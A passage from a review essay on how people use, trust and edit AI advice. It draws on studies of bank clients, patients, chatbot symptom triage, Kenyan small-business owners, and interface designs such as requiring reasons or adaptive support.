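Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time under the joint label and 65% under the AI label. The adjusted difference was 7.1 points, about half as large as in the bank. Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed that an AI would be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker using an AI 76%. Adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the effect of the label.

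Participants also rated how expert the adviser seemed ("cognitive trust") and how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser ("emotional trust"). Among people who had been unsure about many of their first decisions, the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Cognitive trust showed no clear pattern of this kind. The researchers conclude that a human presence reassures people without convincing them that the advice is better.

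This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The researchers tested five possible explanations on 87 people, so there was a fair chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. For someone with average uncertainty, the label did not significantly raise either kind of trust. Adjusting for emotional trust reduced the label's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decisions, so they may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice.

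### Trust in a bad edit

If clients follow a banker because a person's involvement reassures them, they have little reason to become more cautious when the banker makes the AI's advice worse, and they would accept bad corrections as well as good ones.

As with the adjustable exam forecasts, wider use can make up for a small loss of accuracy. Suppose clients are right 60% of the time on their own, and in half of their decisions they follow an AI that is right 73% of the time. Overall, they are right 66.5% of the time. If a banker's involvement leads them to follow the advice in 65% of decisions, they do equally well with advice that is right only 70% of the time.

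Greater trust does harm when the advice is less accurate than the client's own judgement. If the banker's edits lowered the advice's accuracy to 55%, clients who followed it in half of their decisions would be right 57.5% of the time, and clients who followed it in 65% would be right slightly less often. A bank that measured only how often clients followed its advice would wrongly conclude that the second group was doing better.

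Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a human in the loop may encourage over-reliance when trust is misplaced, and they recommend that firms keep monitoring the quality of the advice. Their data do not directly test this risk. The advice was always right on the four loans behind the main field result. It was wrong on three of the ten loans in the online experiment, but the paper does not report whether the banker's label also made people more likely to follow those three recommendations.

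The style of advice can make it more credible, regardless of who wrote it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to judge financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. They kept the recommendation the same and varied the label naming its source separately from the style. Style affected people's judgements more broadly than the label did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. A language model can imitate a planner's style, so its draft may sound professional even if no expert has checked it.

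### Telling patients that AI was involved

In the savings-bank study, a human joined an AI adviser. Medical researchers more often study the reverse, adding AI to a human adviser, and they often find that trust falls. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labelled as coming from a doctor working with AI rather than a doctor alone.

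The two sets of results are compatible, because people may trust a professional who uses AI more than an AI alone but less than a professional who works without one. The bank customers' slight preference for the "banker" label is consistent with this, and the margin of error includes a penalty of up to about 13 points for mentioning the AI.

People can trust a doctor less even when the doctor uses AI only for administrative work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated such a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.66, compared with 3.88 when AI was not mentioned. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in people and organisations. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites other experiments in which people found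 decisions by a doctor with AI support as acceptable and trustworthy as those by a doctor alone.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each person read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors then changed minimally. The replies either had no label or were labeled as written by an AI or a human, regardless of who had written them.

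People preferred the AI-written replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Naming an AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Most people were satisfied in every case: 78% with the AI label, 82% with the human label and 81% with no label. The study did not detect a larger drop in satisfaction for the possible cancer than for the refill.

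The text therefore mattered more than the label. If the two effects simply add up, an AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* similarly reports that people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive made more difference. Seeming intuitive is a poor guide to whether advice is correct, since sound medical advice can be surprising.

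In clinics, a doctor usually revises the AI's draft, but none of the labels in the Duke experiment described this arrangement. In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five possible disclosures, and a third gave first place to a short statement that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording would mislead patients if the AI wrote nearly all of the message, and it may reassure them for the same reason that the banker's name seems to reassure customers.

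Cavalier and colleagues argue that health systems should disclose the use of AI because patients have a right to know and disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly. The same reasoning applies to messages that a professional has reviewed, though California exempts these from its disclosure rule. But the study measured satisfaction with invented messages, so it can't show whether real patients would follow the advice or notice an error in it.

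### When an AI exposes the adviser's mistakes

Labels show who was involved, but not who made a mistake and who fixed it. People could see both in a simulation described in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, found it by asking an AI to check, or was alerted to it by an AI monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

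Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the plan was checked | Adviser made no error | Adviser made an error |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser used a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asked an AI | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Errors made people less willing to return and less trusting of the adviser, although no error affected the final plan. Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there was none to catch. Willingness to return dropped least with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the three drops could be due to chance. The AI in the experiment was never wrong, and a bad timetable is a much smaller risk than a bad investment or diagnosis.

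In a test with higher stakes, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot (*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*). Mistakes again lowered people's opinion of the technician, even though every scan ended successfully. This time the form of AI support also affected their ratings. They rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when there was no AI.

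The technician without AI stopped twice to consult a reference book, even when the scan was fine. People may have taken any request for help as a sign of inexperience. If so, automatic monitoring helped because the technician never had to ask. Being judged this way could discourage professionals from seeking a second opinion in front of a client, even when it would improve the advice.

Professionals also have a reason to keep AI corrections private, since clients penalise them even for mistakes that never reached the client. In the Kenyan clinics, only the clinician saw the AI's alerts. Keeping corrections private protects the professional's reputation, but clients then can't tell an adviser who rarely errs from one whom the AI often corrects.

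## End users who adapt chatbot advice to their own situation

At the savings bank, a banker stood between the AI and the customer, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache or a struggling shop usually has no such intermediary. They decide what to tell the chatbot, judge its answer and live with the result. Many people act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, also cited there, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

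### Supplying facts, choosing and changing

End users know their own circumstances better than any adviser does, but they usually know less about the subject, so they may not know which details the AI needs. For example, a patient can feel exactly where a pain is without realising that the location matters.

Users can refine a chatbot's advice in three ways. They can supply missing facts, such as when the pain began, and ask again; choose among the AI's suggestions; or change a suggestion, for example by using paper loyalty cards where the AI proposed an app. When users supply facts, the AI does the rewriting, but choosing and changing are edits they make themselves. They can depart from the advice as far as they like, whereas some of the exam forecasters could adjust the model's forecasts by only a few percentiles.

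### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people can assess symptoms with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

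In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two medical scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

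The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which had no chatbot, chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

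### Where the information got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a participant described it. This 26-point drop occurred before anyone had to judge the advice. Participants' final answers then named a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models had in the conversations.

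The scoring makes this later loss look worse than it was. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so leaving out something the model mentioned could lower a participant's score but never raise it. A participant who copied down everything the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time.

The share of conditions that were correct is a fairer test of how well people chose. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

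Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Leaving out one fact could change the advice a user got. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who added that the headache had come on suddenly was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, but most people wouldn't know that.

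*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient types and the information a model needs. Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

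The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details, so extra details can make advice worse. In two others, the model gave too much weight to a minor term such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

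Some participants made it harder for the model to help. Several mostly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards their own theory. One seems to have held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later, which is a sensible check but gives the model less information. Two participants explained their decisions partly by how human the model seemed, and one of them mentioned its apparent confidence. But people without medical training could sometimes correct a model. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

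The experiment also shows that using a chatbot can raise trust without improving decisions. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

Participants were acting out a written case, so they knew only what was on the page. Real patients would know more about their symptoms and have more reason to press for a good answer, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

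### What newer models change

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. On their own, they already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could do little to close that gap. To close it, newer models would have to ask better questions and make the most important point harder to miss. The three models had more room to improve at choosing the level of care, which they got right only 56% of the time.

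Tests disagree about how well newer systems judge how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. It recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam, because the model had to pick one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions. They tried five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, and the models did better with messages written the way patients write than in the exam format.

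Neither test included real patients, and simulated ones can be misleading. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did.

Other researchers have built chatbots that ask users for missing facts about their situation before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes one from Google. In interviews, people said they valued its questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a 130-person comparison, participants also preferred the chatbot to the model it was built from, including for efficiency.

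A larger study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one that followed a structured series of steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's health, and about as safe. People who used the structured chatbot were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

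Software can evidently do some of the work of deciding which facts matter. But these two studies measured ratings and feelings, so they don't show whether better questions would have helped the Oxford participants choose the right care.

### Business advice in Kenya

Doctors can agree on the answer to a medical scenario, but a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot how to attract customers will get several plausible ideas, and the best one depends on the shop. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested business advice in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, food stalls and clothing shops.

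In 2023, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp. The other half got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The assistant's instructions were to find out about the business and then offer three to five cheap, practical ideas. Owners could type a number to hear more about an idea. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and showed them how to describe their business in detail. Owners then reported their revenue and profit in four surveys.

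The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better.

The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values, corrected for the number of tests, of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The assistant's effect did not vary significantly with the owner's gender or regular use of ChatGPT before the study.

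### Which advice the owners followed

The two groups used the assistant in much the same way. Weaker owners sent it an average of 19 messages and stronger owners sent 16. They asked about similar topics and got similar advice, with a median of 15 suggestions per owner in each group. The researchers conclude that the difference lay in which suggestions owners carried out.

This explanation is newer than the one in the February 2024 version of the paper, where Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. Both explanations rest on the same experiment, so the change is a reason to treat the current one with some caution.

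Advice that varies in quality can have no effect on average and still greatly affect each user. If half of an adviser's ideas would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%, a user who picks at random can expect no change in profits, while one who recognises the good ideas gains and one drawn to the bad ideas loses.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article by the same researchers, says that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which reduced their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners were more likely to pick ideas that suited their business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

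The appendix partly supports this account. The researchers searched for mentions of discounts or advertising in owners' descriptions of the changes they had made. The figures below for owners with the assistant are adjusted for description length.

| Business before the study | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 41% | 53% |
| Above the median | 55% | 50% |

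The assistant made weaker owners more likely to try discounts or advertising, and the rise is statistically significant. But stronger owners without the assistant mentioned these tactics most often, so the tactics can't be bad for every business. Discounts may do more harm when margins are thin, or weaker owners may run them less well. The researchers did not randomise which suggestions owners followed, so the experiment can't show that discounts and advertising caused the losses.

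Two conversations in the appendix show how differently owners could use the same kind of advice. In one, a milk seller with a below-median business asked what else to sell. The assistant suggested five types of product, and the seller asked for more about dairy. The seller later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The seller asked again, saying that yoghurt hadn't worked, and the assistant first suggested cheese.

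The owner of an above-median business, a fast-food stall next to a minibus station, asked an AI assistant how to stand out from the competition. The assistant suggested serving unusual dishes and sponsoring local events. The owner objected that customers on low incomes wouldn't pay higher prices and that community work could be expensive. The assistant then proposed dishes made with cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper loyalty cards.

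The stall owner objected to particular suggestions by supplying facts the assistant lacked, and the assistant changed those suggestions before any money was at stake. The milk seller supplied similar facts only after trying the idea. The assistant's instructions required it to ask about costs and customers first, but it gave both owners a list of five ideas without asking. Two examples can't show that stronger owners generally argued with the assistant more.

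David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that users need expertise to get the most from AI advice, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can make up for a lack of it.

### Does an expert's input improve everyday advice?

Experts could also improve the advice before anyone acts on it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline.

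Their first study compared AI advice with the forum's own. For each of 50 questions, the researchers took the top-rated reply and another highly rated one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write replies too. Then 161 online workers whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personal trainers and human-resources staff, rated the replies without knowing who had written them. The researchers call these workers experts but acknowledge that they may not strictly be.

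The judges preferred both models' replies to even the top-rated human ones, and by a wider margin when they considered the long-term benefit. They tended to rate GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5. They recognised AI writing more often than they mistook human writing for it, but recognising it did not put them off. Nobody followed the advice, so the study shows only that the AI replies looked better to professional advice-givers.

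The second study tested whether revision could improve the replies. Judges in the first study had noted one thing they would change about each reply. For 25 of the questions, the researchers had a language model revise the top Reddit reply and the GPT-4o reply twice, once by finding and filling gaps on its own and once by following the judges' notes. A new group of 49 judges then ranked the four revised replies.

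| Revised reply | Rank for overall quality | Rank for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit reply, revised by the model alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o reply, revised by the model alone | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o reply, revised using experts' notes | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit reply, revised using experts' notes | 4 | 4 |

On both measures of popularity, each reply ranked higher when the model revised it without the experts' notes than with them. But the notes made replies seem less eager to please, and the Reddit replies revised with them were the least likely to look AI-written.

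The result for the Reddit replies may reflect differences in length more than the difference between unguided and expert editing. The originals averaged 113 words. The model alone expanded them to 317, despite instructions to make only small changes. The versions based on experts' notes averaged 120, because the model was told to stay close to the original length.

The experts also never edited anything themselves. Each had written a brief comment on a stranger's problem, and a model combined several of these comments and applied them. The experts couldn't ask the person questions or check the final text, so the study provides little evidence about what a good coach could do in conversation with a milk seller.

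It also can't show how much either kind of revision improved the original replies, because the second group of judges never saw the originals. Kumar and colleagues warn against comparing these judges' scores with those from the earlier study. In that comparison, revision seems to have helped the Reddit replies but done little for GPT-4o's, apart from making them less sycophantic.

### Precise instructions or broad advice

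Good advice can be hard to use if it is too general. A shopkeeper told to "improve your marketing" still has to work out what to do, while one told to "put a sign by the bus stop" can act at once. But someone who only follows instructions may not know what to do when the situation changes.

Sinchaisri (2026) presents two experiments on this trade-off in the talk *Algorithmic Advice*. Participants played a game in which they drove an electric car through several stops and tried to finish as quickly as possible. Each charging stop added a fixed 30 minutes, so charging for two stretches of road at once could save time. But charging slowed as the battery filled, so charging for one stretch at a time was sometimes faster. Running out of power added 300 minutes.

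Some players got precise tips and others got broad ones. Suppose the battery is empty, each minute of driving uses 1% of it, and the next stretch takes 15 minutes plus up to 20 minutes of traffic. The precise tip would be to charge 35%, while the broad tip would be to charge just enough for this stretch, which leaves the player to work out the number.

In the first experiment, with 102 players, those given precise tips followed them more closely than those given broad tips, and did better while the tips lasted. After the tips stopped, players given broad tips tended to do better, most clearly when traffic was complex and on a longer route. By then, 76% of the broad-tip group were still using the best strategy, compared with 55% of the precise-tip group. Sinchaisri calls the later performance difference on the longer route consistent but not yet conclusive.

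Players given broad tips had also varied their charging more while they were receiving tips. Sinchaisri suggests that working out each amount themselves taught these players why the strategy worked.

A second experiment, with 400 players, tested how far this learning carried over. As before, players who had received broad tips did better later when the route stayed the same but the traffic changed. They had no advantage on a completely new route. Their learning seems to have helped only when the new problem resembled the old one.

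Some players in the second experiment also got a reason with each tip, for example that charging for two stretches at once avoids another 30-minute stop. With the reasons added, players who had received precise tips later did as well as those who had received broad ones. A chatbot may therefore be able to tell people what to do and also teach them, though this evidence comes from a single game and the talk omits the size of most effects.

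The right balance also depends on whether the user will face the decision again. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs a clear instruction to go to hospital and has little use for a general lesson about headaches. A shopkeeper sets prices every week, so the reasoning behind a suggested price cut may be more useful than the suggestion itself.

Explaining the reason for advice could also help users notice when it doesn't fit their situation. If a chatbot recommends a discount because customers are leaving for cheaper rivals, a shopkeeper whose customers are leaving because of poor service can see that the discount won't help. Sinchaisri's experiments did not test this, because the tips were always the best move in the game, so players never had to reject one.

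## Interfaces that ask for reasons, mark doubtful passages or adapt to the user

A chatbot that explains its advice gives the user something to check. An interface can also ask the user to explain why they are accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Other designs highlight the parts of a draft most likely to be wrong, vary the help from person to person, or make corrections easier. A system can also skip editing and combine the person's judgement with the AI's by a fixed rule.

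### Giving a reason for each decision

Fildes and Goodwin wanted demand planners to write down a reason for each adjustment, but none of the companies they observed did so effectively. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a similar requirement on 129 students in a data science course at an American university.

Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 made eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. A third drew the wrong conclusion from possible results, and the last put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which does not suit a short proposal. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. About half only accepted or rejected each suggestion,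 while the others also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for students who did not accept all eight | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Requiring students to give reasons made them clearly less likely to accept flawed suggestions, for all four types of flaw. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but that difference could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the requirement could have lowered acceptance of sound suggestions by about 5 percentage points at most, so students missed few of them because of it, if any.

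These rates imply that students who only made decisions got about 4.6 of the eight right, hardly better than the four they would have got right by accepting everything. Students who gave reasons got about 5.8 right.

Asking for reasons took about three extra minutes per student and prevented about one bad revision each. In ordinary use, preventing one would probably take longer, because half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, a far higher share than current models usually produce. If only one in eight had been flawed, and asking for reasons had still reduced the uptake of flawed suggestions by 24 points, students would have spent about 12 extra minutes for each bad revision avoided.

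Making people decide on each suggestion separately does not seem to be enough. A third group of students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether students benefited from writing the reasons or just from spending longer on the task. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, though a general suspicion would probably have made them reject more of the sound ones too.

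Many of the reasons were superficial. Students often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a phrase such as "worth adding", and some repeated the same phrase for several suggestions. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

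Requiring written reasons therefore suits people who know enough to catch an error but might not stop to look for one. It helps people without that knowledge less, and Tao and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups. A doctor could justify every sentence of a drafted reply without noticing that it omits a dangerous diagnosis. People who have to give reasons all day may also start to paste in stock phrases, so it makes sense to require reasons only for the most important decisions.

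### Marking the doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to save editors effort by marking the words most likely to be wrong. Professional translators are a good group to test it on, because many of them correct machine translations for a living.

In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti and colleagues had 42 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some translators worked with plain text, while others saw possible errors highlighted. The highlights were based on corrections by human editors, a program trained to detect errors, or the translation model's uncertainty about its words. The researchers logged the translators' edits and working time, and people then assessed the quality of the corrected translations.

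The highlights' effect on speed and quality depended on the kind of text, the language and how fast the translator worked. Highlights from people and from software differed only modestly in their effect, so a more accurate error detector may not help professionals much.

One possible reason is that highlights change how people read the rest of the text. Suppose a translation contains ten errors, and a translator working without highlights finds seven. A program then highlights 20 words, six of which are errors. If the translator corrects all six but reads the rest less carefully and finds only one of the other four errors, the total is still seven. The translator also has to check 14 correct words. A company testing highlighting should therefore count the errors that editors miss outside the highlights as well as those they correct inside them.

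Highlighting suits editors who can judge a marked word at a glance and will still read everything else. A layperson may not be able to tell a false alarm from a real error, and could make a correct passage worse because the software marked it. Ordinary highlighting also can't show that the advice has left something out.

### Who edits heavily and who edits lightly

A design that makes people stop and think is most useful for those who would otherwise edit too little. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) found large differences in how much people edit, some of them linked to education.

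The researchers asked 297 people with computer science backgrounds to prepare research abstracts for an imaginary conference. Each person edited three abstracts, which either came from published papers or were GPT-4o's summaries of the same research. The researchers told about half the participants whether a human or an AI had written their abstracts. To encourage careful work, they paid a participant a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of the participant's three abstracts, chosen at random.

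The researchers measured editing by *edit distance*, the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one.

| Abstract | Source disclosed to the editor? | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

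When editors did not know the source, they changed the AI's abstracts less than the human ones on average, but editors with a doctorate changed the AI's abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, while less experienced writers take its fluency as a sign of quality. Editors rated the AI's abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68 for the human ones), and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable.

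When editors were told whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they made significantly fewer changes to the human-written ones, perhaps out of respect for the original authors. They also changed AI-written abstracts less, but that could be chance. The paper concludes that AI abstracts received more extensive edits after disclosure, but on average the edits were less extensive. The study also doesn't show that disclosure narrowed the gap between editors with and without a doctorate. The people who edited AI text less after disclosure were mainly those willing to use AI themselves.

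More editing does not necessarily make an abstract better. The study does not report whether the abstracts edited by people with doctorates were accepted more often. Reviewers accepted somewhat more AI-written abstracts when the editors knew that AI had written them, though this could also be due to chance. Those editors made fewer changes on average, so extra editing can't explain the increase.

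The amount of editing also varied widely between individuals. In all four groups, the standard deviation of the edit distance was larger than the average. Requiring everyone to justify each AI sentence they kept might help an inexperienced writer who was about to submit the draft almost untouched, but it would mostly slow down an expert who was already rewriting it.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people try two assistants for choosing investments. One recommended funds, while the other commented on the user's written reasoning, much as AI might comment on a human draft. The commenting assistant led to slightly better decisions and fitted better with people's own thinking, but the recommending assistant took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

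### Choosing the help for each person

If no single design suits everyone, software could choose between several. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses separately for each question.

Participants had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person. One of these was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and for whom pilates, tai chi and yoga suit the goal of flexibility better than running, dancing and skipping. For each question, the system chose one of four kinds of help:

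- no help
- an explanation only, such as the fact that pilates improves flexibility
- a recommended set of exercises with an explanation
- a button that the participant could click to see the recommendation and explanation

The system based its choice on five facts: the topic of the question, whether the AI's answer was correct, the participant's record on that topic, their score on a short test at the start, and their *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. The researchers measured need for cognition with four survey questions. With four topics and two possible values for each of the other facts, there were 64 possible situations.

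To find out which help worked best in each situation, Buçinca and colleagues first gave 142 people help chosen more or less at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds the actions that lead to the highest reward. The reward for each question was

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later

"Accuracy now" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Accuracy later" is scored the same way on a later question about the same topic, which the person answers without help. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much learning counts. When λ is 0, the system in effect picks the kind of help that most often led to a right answer in the same situation, and when λ is 1, it picks the kind that led to the best results later.

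The system had little data to learn from. The 142 people each answered 24 questions for which help was possible, giving 3,408 answers. That is an average of about 13 answers for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help.

The researchers tested the system in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. The table shows the average share of right answers in the larger experiment, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

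| Kind of support | With support: low need for cognition | With support: high need for cognition | Later test: low | Later test: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, aimed at accuracy | 77% | 75% | 62% | 63% |
| Adaptive, aimed at learning | 68% | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Adaptive, aimed at both | 73% | 72% | 62% | 64% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 67% | 69% | 58% | 63% |
| Always an explanation only | 70% | 69% | 66% | 62% |

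Support aimed at accuracy beat the usual recommendation and explanation by 10 percentage points for people with a low need for cognition and by 6 points for the others. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, says in its announcement that people working with the system did better than both humans alone and the AI alone "in many cases". Only one of the two groups clearly beat the AI in each experiment, people with a high need for cognition in the first and people with a low one in the second.

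However, the researchers told the system whether the AI's answer to each question was correct, which is information no real system would have. The system learned to hide the recommendation or put it behind a button when the answer was wrong. Because each question had only two options, a system with this information could work out the right answer and would not need to ask anyone. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment clean. The results show that hiding wrong answers helps people, but the experiment did not test whether software can identify those answers without being told.

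A real system would have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right. If people follow whatever recommendation they see, the system should hide it only when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right about 59% of the time without help, so hiding a recommendation with a 50% chance of being right would improve their accuracy, while hiding one with a 70% chance would reduce it. If the AI gives wrong answers high confidence scores, the system will show people those answers.

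Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from support aimed at learning than from support aimed at accuracy, but the second experiment did not replicate this. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that one reason may be that the explanations gave facts about exercise but did not teach people how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

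Learning can also conflict with accuracy. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. A company training new staff might accept more mistakes for a while in return for better skills, but an emergency department would not.

When help was behind a button, people with a low need for cognition clicked it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Even in a system that doesn't adapt to the user, optional help may therefore miss some of the people who would benefit from it. Penda Health in Nairobi had a similar problem when its clinicians had to click for feedback, and solved it by making the check automatic.

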